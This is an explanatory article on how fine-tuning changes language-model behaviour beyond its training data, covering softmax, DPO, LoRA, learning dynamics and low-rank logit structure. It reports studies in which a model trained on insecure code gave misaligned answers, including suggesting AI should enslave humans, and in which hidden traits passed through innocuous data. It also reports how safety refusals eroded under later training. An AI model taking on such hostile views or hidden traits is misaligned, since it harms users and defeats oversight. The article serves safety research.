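# How fine-tuning shifts output probabilities along directions unrelated to the training content

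## What fine-tuning changes in a language model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use a much smaller dataset to give a general model a skill, a style or a set of rules. This often changes more than the examples cover, although developers usually expect the rest of the model's behavior to stay the same. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions unrelated to the training text, and in the strangest cases a person who read every training example would find no sign of the change in them.

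Explaining this takes a little machinery: what a language model computes, what fine-tuning adjusts, and how to put a number on a general behaviour.

### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can choose from, has about 100,000 entries in many models, by the estimate of Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. At each step the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

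Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them cancels out. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. And since the probabilities must sum to one, raising a single logit lowers the probability of every other token.

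A whole response has a probability too, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms (natural ones, throughout) turns the product into a sum:

log Pr(r | p) = Σₜ log Pr(rₜ | p, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

The log-probability of response r to prompt p is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes add up. Suppose training makes each token of a 100-token response about 5% more probable, which raises each token's log-probability by 0.05. The log-probability of the response then rises by 5, making the response about 148 times as probable, although no single token would look unusual on its own.

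### Why log-odds are the natural scale

Most behaviours of interest, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal, can appear in many different responses. If a fraction q of a model's responses show the behaviour, its odds are q/(1 − q), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians also call the log-odds the logit, but here "logit" always means the raw score of a token. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns log-odds back into a probability.

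Adding 4.6 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 100. What that does to the probability depends entirely on the starting point:

| Share of responses before | Share after adding 4.6 to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 99% |

The same shift in log-odds can therefore raise one rare behaviour to a probability of about one half and leave another too rare to notice. A tester who samples a hundred answers would probably miss the change in the top row, even though it is as large in log-odds as the changes in the other rows.

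Some experiments support treating log-odds as the scale on which influences add. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, such as things a psychopath would say. They varied the number of example answers in that character in the prompt, and the strength of a steering vector, which pushes the model's internal activations towards the character. The log-odds of an in-character answer rose roughly linearly with the vector's strength, so the probability followed an S-curve, and the effects of the examples and the vector added up. A mathematical model with four fitted parameters predicted the probabilities at strengths left out of the fit with a correlation of 0.98. The linear relationship held only over a limited range of strengths,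 and steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The experiments did not change the model's weights, so they apply to fine-tuning only by analogy.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts with responses to imitate. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its logits, to increase the sum of the log-probabilities of those responses:

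maximise Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | pᵢ)

Fine-tuning increases the sum of the training responses' log-probabilities in many small steps, each along the gradient, the direction in weight space that increases the sum fastest. The sum includes only the training prompts and responses. But the model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a step that raises one response's log-probability will generally change those of other responses.

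Sometimes a developer has no ideal response to imitate and can only judge which of two is better. The data then consists of preference pairs: a prompt p, a chosen response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The older way to use such data was to train a separate reward model on the judgements and then to optimise the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both stages. Their method, DPO, keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Write g(r) for the amount by which the log-probability of r in the model under training exceeds its log-probability in the reference. The DPO loss for one pair is then

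loss = −log σ( β · ( g(r⁺) − g(r⁻) ) )

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's gain rises relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. A preference dataset therefore trains a model on the contrast between two texts, and a feature that both texts share equally has much less influence than it would in supervised fine-tuning.

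The parameter β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the goal of maximising a reward minus β times a penalty for drifting. In practice, β affects how much weight each pair receives in the gradient. This weight is σ(−β · (g(r⁺) − g(r⁻))), where g is the log-probability a response has gained relative to the reference. It starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair. If the chosen response has already gained 20 units of log-probability on the rejected one, the weight is still 0.12 with β = 0.1, but only about 0.00005 with β = 0.5, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

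### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Much of the research on unexpected effects uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is d by k, B is d by r, and A is r by k, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the update. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

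LoRA often loses nothing on the training task compared with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. With small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning when its learning rate (the size of each training step) was about ten times higher. It did worse once the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. The supervised experiments compared the methods by their loss, which depends only on how well the model predicts the task's text, so two models with similar losses can still behave differently elsewhere. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the weights and found that the two methods produce matrices with very different structure. A result about unrelated behaviour under LoRA may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning or for a different rank.

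### Defining a trait with a system prompt

To study changes in behaviours that the training data does not contain, researchers need a way to specify a behaviour without giving examples of it. They can use a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before a conversation to set how the model should behave throughout, such as "You really love owls" or "Always respond in Spanish". In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) use system prompts to encode the behaviours they want to induce. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on that work with the same title, explain that they do so because loving owls or always speaking Spanish is a general instruction that applies to every answer rather than to a particular one. A trait here means a general behaviour that a system prompt can describe.

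The definition has a practical payoff, because it gives every response a number. Take a prompt p and a response r, and compute the log-probability of r with the trait's system prompt s in place and again without it:

trait score = log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p)

"I really love owls" will score well above zero for the owl prompt. A cake recipe or a list of numbers also has an owl score, and we can compute it without deciding whether the text is about owls. The log-linear model is built from the same quantities and approximates the log-probabilities of whole responses by inner products of vectors.

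Fine-tuning and the test that follows are both normally run without a system prompt. The test measures whether the fine-tuned model now behaves as the original model does when prompted to show the trait. The method is imprecise because a sentence only approximates a trait, and a different wording would give somewhat different scores. The definition also excludes any behaviour that no prompt reliably produces.

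### Off-target shifts

An off-target shift is a change in a trait that the fine-tuning data neither states nor shows. For example, answering in Spanish is an off-target shift if the model was fine-tuned on English text, but not if it was fine-tuned on Spanish text. Syla and Li call such results "subliminal effects". The term covers two situations, which differ in how much of the shift a reader of the data could have guessed.

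Sometimes the training data is related in meaning to the new behaviour. In the best-known case, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the training examples as ones in which the assistant always supplies code with security flaws, without any warning and without the user having asked for it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the journal version. On a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley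 and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, and the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

Flawed code by itself was not enough to produce the effect. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original paper, included control datasets of secure code and of insecure code with an educational framing. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control made the model misaligned, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, does give misaligned answers when the test questions contain cues from the training prompts.

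The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On their 48 pre-registered questions, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts and compared each model trained on insecure code with a matching model trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the flaws from the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four of the large models it covers, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. Size cannot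 fully explain the effect, since Betley and colleagues had also reported it in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters.

The choice of test prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string. A test that lacks the right cue can therefore miss a large off-target shift.

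The insecure-code result has an intuitive explanation. An assistant that slips security holes into a user's program is behaving like a malicious one, so training may have strengthened malice in general along with the habit of writing insecure code. Syla and Li suggest a similar explanation. It depends on the training data having a theme that the new behaviour can extend.

In other cases the data has no visible relation to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

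A shared theme of malice can link bad code to bad advice, but no comparable theme links a list of numbers to a bird. To cover both cases, an explanation of how data can change a behaviour it never shows has to start with the model's output probabilities and how a training step on one response changes the probabilities of the others.

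## How one training example changes the probability of other responses

If a training step is small, a fairly simple formula gives its effect on the log-probabilities of responses to any other prompt. Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived this formula for language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extending earlier work on image classifiers.

### The one-step decomposition

Let x_u be the training prompt, y_u its response, and x_o some other prompt at which we observe the model. Suppose for now that every response is a single token. Write z(x) for the logits at prompt x, π(x) for the probabilities that the softmax makes from them, and L for the training loss, −log π(y_u | x_u). Plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights θ by

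Δθ = −η · ∇L(x_u, y_u)

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately its own gradient multiplied by Δθ. Both the loss at x_u and the log-probabilities at x_o depend on the weights only through the logits. The chain rule therefore splits each gradient into two factors: how the logits depend on the weights, and how the loss or log-probability depends on the logits. Multiplying everything together gives

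Δlog π(x_o) ≈ −η · A(x_o) · K(x_o, x_u) · G(x_u, y_u)

If the vocabulary has V tokens, the result is a list of V numbers, one for each possible next token at x_o. G is also a list of V numbers, and K and A are V-by-V matrices. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

In supervised fine-tuning, the error term G equals π(x_u) minus a vector with a 1 for the training token and a 0 for every other token. If the model gives the training token a probability of 30%, that token's entry in G is −0.7, and each other token's entry is its current probability. The step therefore pushes the training token's logit up and the other logits down, and the push weakens as the model learns the example.

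K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which determines how much the push at x_u changes the logits at x_o. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, one of a token's logit at x_o and the other of a token's logit at x_u. When the inner product is positive, a step that raises the logit at x_u also raises the logit at x_o. When the gradients are orthogonal, the step has no first-order effect on the logit at x_o. The kernel measures how similar two contexts are by the weights they share, which may not match the similarity a human reader would see.

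A turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It equals I − 1π(x_o)ᵀ, so it subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. If a step raises all the logits at x_o by the same amount, A gives zero, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For longer responses, the model is trained to predict each token from the prompt and the earlier tokens of the training response, so each position acts as a separate context with its own error term. The change at one position of an observed response is the sum of the effects from all the training positions. The kernel now depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so the formula also covers how learning one answer to a question changes the probability of a different answer to the same question.

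### A worked example with two contexts

A toy model with two tokens, "yes" and "no", represents each context by a fixed feature vector h and computes the logits as W·h. Training changes only the matrix W. Two contexts have feature vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.1, so the contexts are nearly unrelated. All logits start at zero, so each token has a 50% probability in both contexts.

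If we now train the model to say "yes" in the first context, the error term is (−0.5, +0.5). The kernel is the identity matrix within the first context and 0.1 times the identity matrix between the two contexts. One step with η = 1 changes the logits in the first context by +0.5 and −0.5, which opens a gap of 1 between them. The same step changes the logits in the second context by +0.05 and −0.05, which opens a gap of 0.1.

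Every later step keeps this ratio of ten to one. When the gap in the first context reaches 5, the gap in the second is 0.5. "Yes" has a probability of 99.3% in the first context and 62% in the second, although the training data never included the second context.

With an inner product of −0.1, the same training would have lowered "yes" to 38% in the second context. Training longer on the same example would have little further effect, because the error on the "yes" token has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. A larger shift requires other examples whose small effects are in the same direction.

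### The stable-kernel assumption

The ratio stayed at ten to one because the feature vectors never changed. In a real network, training also changes the features, and therefore the kernel. Theorists often assume that the kernel stays constant, which is nearly true for very wide networks with a suitable initialisation and a very small learning rate. Ren and Sutherland concede that this assumption may be too strong for fine-tuning language models.

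Most of their conclusions need only a weaker assumption. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) assumes that the ranking of contexts by how much a training example affects them should stay roughly the same during training. Ren tested this on a small network that learned to classify images of handwritten digits over about 1,000 passes through the data. The overall size of the kernel changed a great deal, but the ranking among the digits was fairly stable after the first 30 passes or so. For example, training on a 4 kept affecting the predictions for 9s more than those for dissimilar digits, so these small effects could accumulate. Partway through training, the network gave 9 too much probability when shown a 4.

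Language models differ greatly from digit classifiers, and measuring their full kernel is impractical, so the evidence from them is mostly indirect. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

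In supervised fine-tuning, the chosen responses became more probable throughout. The probabilities of random English sentences and of paraphrases that the models never saw in training rose slightly at first and then fell, while those of shuffled words fell from the start. Ren and Sutherland attribute the early rise to the kernel, through which learning one piece of ordinary English makes other ordinary English more probable. This effect fades as the model learns the training responses, and the alternatives become less probable because probabilities must sum to one. The explanation fits the curves, but it relies on a guess about which texts have a large kernel entry, based on how similar they look.

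In one result, training a model on a question and its correct answer also made that answer steadily more probable as a response to an unrelated question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

### From tokens to traits

A trait such as refusing harmful requests can appear in many different responses, so to measure how training changes the trait, we need the change in their total probability. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a formula for this change. The paper calls the total probability of responses that meet some criterion the "alignment score", but the criterion can be anything a judge can check, including positive sentiment or harmful advice, so we call this score the trait rate, S.

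Take a single-token response again. Let π⁺ be the probability that the response shows the trait, and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ the probability that it does not. Let π̃⁺ be the model's token distribution among responses that show the trait, and π̃⁻ its distribution among the rest. If a training step changes the logits by Δz, then

ΔS ≈ π⁺π⁻ · (π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)ᵀ · Δz

The last part, a projection, is the average logit change over trait tokens minus the average over non-trait tokens, with each token weighted by how often the model uses it within its group. Suppose a model asked for its favourite animal answers "owl" 10% of the time, and "dolphin" makes up 80% of its other answers. A training step raises the logit of "owl" by 0.3 and that of "dolphin" by 0.1, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The projection is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. We multiply this by π⁺π⁻ = 0.09 to find that the trait rate rises by about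 2 percentage points.

The factor π⁺π⁻ is largest, at 0.25, when the trait rate is 50%, and falls to about 0.001 when the rate is 0.1%. Dividing the change in the trait's probability by this factor gives the change in its log-odds, which in the single-token case is the projection, 0.22.

For longer responses, the theorem adds up such terms over every position and every opening the model might write, weighting each opening by its probability. At each point, π⁺ is the chance, given the text so far, that the finished response will show the trait. Once a response opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't", it is almost certain to be a refusal, so π⁺π⁻ is close to zero and changes to later tokens hardly affect the refusal rate.

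### The driving and rebound terms

The next step is to replace Δz with the change that fine-tuning actually causes, −η·K·G. In supervised fine-tuning, G is the model's own distribution at the training prompt, π, minus the distribution of the training data, p. Each of the two gives one term:

ΔS ≈ η · π⁺π⁻ · (driving + rebound)

driving = (π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)ᵀ · K · p

rebound = −(π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)ᵀ · K · π

The driving term is positive when the kernel links the training tokens more strongly to the model's responses that show the trait than to its other responses. The training text doesn't have to show the trait itself. For example, a list of numbers can have a positive driving term for owls if raising the probability of those numbers also raises the logits of owl-related tokens more than the logits of competing tokens.

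The rebound term depends on the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, where the kernel is the identity matrix, it equals −π⁺·Σ(π̃⁺)² + π⁻·Σ(π̃⁻)². It usually works against a trait that is already common, and more strongly when the model expresses the trait with few tokens. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its other answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every refusal uses the same token, the rebound term is −0.89. If the refusals are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is −0.08.

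Rebound occurs only with further training, though the word may suggest otherwise. If the training data exactly matches the model's own predictions, the driving and rebound terms cancel and the trait rate does not change. The two terms are parts of a single error, and separating them is useful mainly because only one depends on the new data.

Huang and colleagues tested the consequences with full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They used base models that had been only briefly trained to follow instructions. In most experiments, the first stage trained the model towards a trait on 8,192 examples and the second stage trained it back. The traits were safe answers to harmful requests, misaligned advice, and positive or negative film reviews. In each case the trait rate quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first stage lasted. A few steps of training on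 good advice removed most of the misalignment.

To test the effect of narrow training data, researchers taught models to refuse using four datasets built from the same harmful prompts. The narrowest paired every prompt with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The next used ten stock refusals, the third used safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the broadest contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical. Models trained on the narrower datasets reached lower safety rates and lost their safety faster in a second stage of training, even when that stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with no particular connection to safety. Training on ordinary instructions therefore changed how the models responded to harmful prompts, and the speed of the change depended on how they had learned to refuse.

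The experiments also found that a trait can leave a trace after it has disappeared from the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues picked checkpoints from the second stage at which the trait rate was back to its original level, within 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment and 3 for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage relearned the trait faster. In Gemma-2-2B, the first-stage text also remained more probable than it had been before any of this training. The table gives the log-probability per token, averaged over three runs:

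| First-stage data | Before training | After 128 first-stage steps and reversal | After 1,024 first-stage steps and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |
| Positive reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Negative reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |

Safe answers gained 0.34 in log-probability per token, or about 34 over a 100-token response, even though the model's measured safety rate had not changed. A tester looking only at behaviour would see no difference from the original model. The gain could come from a remnant of the trait or just from familiarity with the style and subject of the first-stage text, and this measure cannot separate the two.

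These experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions but do not measure the driving and rebound terms. Huang and colleagues say measuring them is intractable at this scale. The misalignment rates are also based on only 44 test prompts and an automated judge.

### How pushing down one response raises another

In preference training with DPO, each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, so the formula has one kernel and one error term for each of them, with opposite signs. The probability taken from the rejected response often goes to responses other than the chosen one.

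The reason lies in the softmax. Pushing down a token's log-probability lowers its own logit, but it also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. A token at 80% gets a large boost and a token at 4% almost none. The table shows one such step with a step size of 1, starting from the same four probabilities each time:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
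|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the unlikely token D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A gains nine points, mostly from B and C. Pushing down the likely token A has a much milder effect and spreads the probability over all the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect and proved that it occurs in logistic regression. It is strongest when the rejected token is very unlikely and the distribution has a sharp peak, as it often does in a pretrained language model.

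If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the effects of the two pushes on other tokens cancel, and there is no squeezing. But two responses usually diverge after a few words. From then on, the push against the rejected response acts in contexts that don't occur in the chosen response, so the effects no longer cancel.

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and all the paraphrases became less probable. To find what had become more probable, they looked up the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the chosen responses from about −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is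 why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long DPO training.

Squeezing is a second way that fine-tuning can cause an off-target shift. The direction of the shift depends largely on which responses the model was already likely to give, so training on a preference dataset could strengthen an existing tendency that none of the dataset's responses show.

The squeezing effect depends on how unlikely the rejected responses are, so one possible remedy is to make them more likely before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland did this by first running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in models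 that process images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO reduces the weight of such pairs, but often by too little.

Another remedy is to change the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly along directions where the loss curves steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises such curvature, reduces squeezing.

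### Where the first-order approximation fails

The one-step formula omits terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it is less accurate for large steps, such as the first step in the two-context example, where η = 1. For the first context, the formula predicts that the log-probability of "yes" will rise by 0.5, but it actually rises by 0.38. For the second context, the predicted rise is 0.05 and the actual rise is 0.049. The approximation is better for weakly related contexts because their logits move less, and these contexts matter most for off-target shifts.

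A and G change with the probabilities, so they need to be recomputed during training. Ten steps at the initial rate would raise the log-probability of "yes" in the first context by 5, but a token that starts at 50% can gain at most 0.69. Applying the formula once to a whole training run can therefore give very inaccurate predictions, even if the kernel never changes.

A changing kernel is harder to correct for. If training also raised the inner product of the two feature vectors to 0.3, a gap of 5 in the first context could produce a gap of about 1.5 in the second, and the probability of "yes" there would reach 82% instead of 62%. Ren accepts that higher-order effects can matter over long training, and defends the first-order analysis only for short stretches with a small learning rate. Huang and colleagues limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data and exclude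 pretraining.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with the neural tangent kernel when training penalises distance from the pretrained weights. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, but small learning rates and short runs also help keep the weights close to their pretrained values.

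The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning, including the experiments of Huang and colleagues, uses a variant of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. This changes which contexts a step affects, so the kernel above is no longer exactly correct.

Even where the approximation holds, the full kernel is too large to use directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix linking one position in a response to one position in another response has ten billion entries. Predicting how a dataset will change a trait requires a much more compact description of how responses are related.

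## The log-linear model of whole responses

Aden-Ali and colleagues propose a description that needs only one vector for each system prompt and one for each response. The inner product of the two vectors approximates the log-probability of the whole response:

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ(s) is the state vector of the model under system prompt s, and ψ(p, r) is the response vector for response r to prompt p. Every vector has d entries. The state vector does not depend on the response, and the response vector does not depend on the system prompt. This is a strong restriction, because a language model could in principle handle every combination of system prompt and response differently.

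Subtracting the log-probability without a system prompt gives the trait score:

trait score ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

The difference φ(s) − φ(∅) is the trait direction. If the approximation holds, this one vector determines how an instruction to love owls changes the log-probability of every response, including lists of numbers, to every prompt.

### A matrix of rank two

Syla and Li restate the hypothesis as a claim about a matrix. Each row corresponds to a system prompt, each column corresponds to a prompt and response pair, and each entry is the log-probability of the response. In the invented example below, "Owl" and "Dolphin" are answers to a question about the model's favourite animal, and the other two responses answer requests for numbers and for a recipe.

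| System prompt | "Owl" | "Dolphin" | List of numbers | Cake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | −1.0 | −20.00 | −40.00 |
| "You really love owls" | −0.5 | −2.5 | −19.80 | −40.10 |
| "You quite like owls" | −2.0 | −1.6 | −19.92 | −40.04 |

The bottom row is 0.6 times the top row plus 0.4 times the middle row. Only two rows are independent, so the matrix has rank 2, and vectors with two entries can reproduce it. From top to bottom, the state vectors for the rows are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.4). The response vector for the list of numbers is (−20, 0.2), where −20 is its log-probability without a system prompt and 0.2 is its trait score for "You really love owls". Its inner product with (1, 0.4) is −19.92, as in the table.

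The same holds for any d. If every entry is an inner product of two vectors of length d, the matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, so its rank is at most d. Conversely, any matrix of rank d can be factored this way. The log-linear hypothesis therefore means that the matrix of log-probabilities is close to a matrix of low rank. In the small example, the vectors contain more numbers than the table, but for a matrix with a million rows, a million columns and rank 10,000, they would contain 2% as many numbers as the matrix.

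The split into state vectors and response vectors is not unique. For example, doubling the second entry of every state vector and halving the second entry of every response vector leaves all the inner products unchanged. The lengths of the vectors and the angles between them therefore depend on the choice of split.

The formula also cannot be exact for every response, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with probabilities of 90% and 10% under one system prompt and 10% and 90% under another. The formula would give each response a probability of 30% for a state vector halfway between those of the two system prompts, for a total of 60%. It therefore needs a correction that depends on the system prompt and the prompt to bring the total to 100%. This correction cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

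### The softmax bottleneck

An inner-product form holds by construction for a single next token. The last layer of nearly every language model turns the text so far into a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and its logit is the inner product of the two. A matrix of these logits, with texts as rows and next tokens as columns, therefore has a rank no greater than that length, however many texts it includes. Researchers have called this limit the softmax bottleneck since 2017.

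The guarantee does not extend to longer responses, because the vector for the text so far can depend on that text in any way. Golowich and colleagues give the extreme example of a model whose next-token matrix has rank 1. After any text, its logits are a fixed list of numbers multiplied by a factor c, which can be any function of the text. If c is 1 when the second half of the text repeats the first and 0 otherwise, then the matrix of c values, with first halves as rows and second halves as columns, is an identity matrix. Its rank is the number of possible halves, which grows exponentially with their length.

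Golowich and colleagues also proved what exact low rank for sequences would require. The model would have to behave like a simple machine that carries a state of d numbers. Each token it reads multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and the next logits are inner products with the new state. After system prompt s and further tokens f₁ … f_k, the logit of token z is then

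b_z · M(f_k) ⋯ M(f₁) φ(s)

where b_z is a fixed vector for token z at that position. Everything to the left of φ(s) depends only on the text after the system prompt, so we can multiply it out into a single vector. Adding these vectors over the tokens of a response gives its response vector, apart from the correction that makes the probabilities sum to one.

In such a model, a small set of texts would be enough to describe all the others. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) points out that if the rank is d, the row of any other text is a weighted sum of the rows of d "basis" histories. Transformers do not update a state in this way, so whether they come close to low rank is an empirical question.

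### Measuring the rank of real models

Golowich and colleagues defined the extended logit matrix. Each row represents a history (the text so far), and each column pairs a future (a text that could come next) with a token that might follow it. Each entry is the token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. With enough futures, a row contains everything needed to compute the log-probability of any continuation.

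For the main experiments, Golowich and colleagues took 200-character passages from Wikipedia and cut each at a random point at least 50 characters in. They used the openings of half the passages as histories and the endings of the other half as futures. Almost every matrix entry therefore comes from joining text from one article to text from another. With 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, the full matrix would have about ten trillion entries. They kept only the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future on its own, which left about five billion entries. Using 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

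Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its singular values give their sizes in decreasing order. The best rank-r approximation keeps only the r largest of these matrices. In a random matrix of this shape, the singular values are all about the same size, so no low-rank approximation works well. In the trained language models, the singular values followed a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−α.

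An exponent α of one half is the dividing line. Above it, some fixed rank achieves any chosen relative error, however large the matrix becomes. Below it, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix. In a very large matrix that follows the power law, the relative error shrinks like r^(1/2 − α), which gives the last column of this table:

| Model | Exponent α | Growth in rank needed to halve the error |
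|---|---|---|
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 13,000 times |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 43,000 times |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 60,000 times |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 86,000 times |
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 230 million times |
| OLMo-1b, untrained | 0.374 | No fixed rank is enough |

All five trained models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, are above the line, but not by much. A fixed rank is enough in theory, but that rank could be enormous. The fits also leave out the largest singular value, so the errors are relative to what remains after removing it.

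The power law hardly changed when Golowich and colleagues cut the matrix to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of its entries. This is their main reason for expecting it to hold for matrices far too large to compute. However, they note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows. For OLMo-7b, a further fall of 0.04 would put the exponent below one half.

The low-rank structure comes from training. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent well below one half. Its low-rank approximation error dropped sharply early in pretraining, then rose slowly. This rise and the larger OLMo model's lower exponent could mean that the approximation gets worse as models grow and train for longer. The experiments only covered models up to 7 billion parameters, so this remains uncertain.

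Singular values weight all logits equally, including those of tokens that the model would almost never produce. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average amount by which the approximation understates the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's true distribution, so likely tokens count more. As the rank rose from 5 to 500, the KL divergence for OLMo-7b fell from several tenths to about 0.1 per token, again roughly as a power law.

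### Relations between texts

If the matrix is close to low rank, many of its rows are close to weighted sums of other rows. These relations could reflect something about the texts, or they could hold only for one model or one choice of futures.

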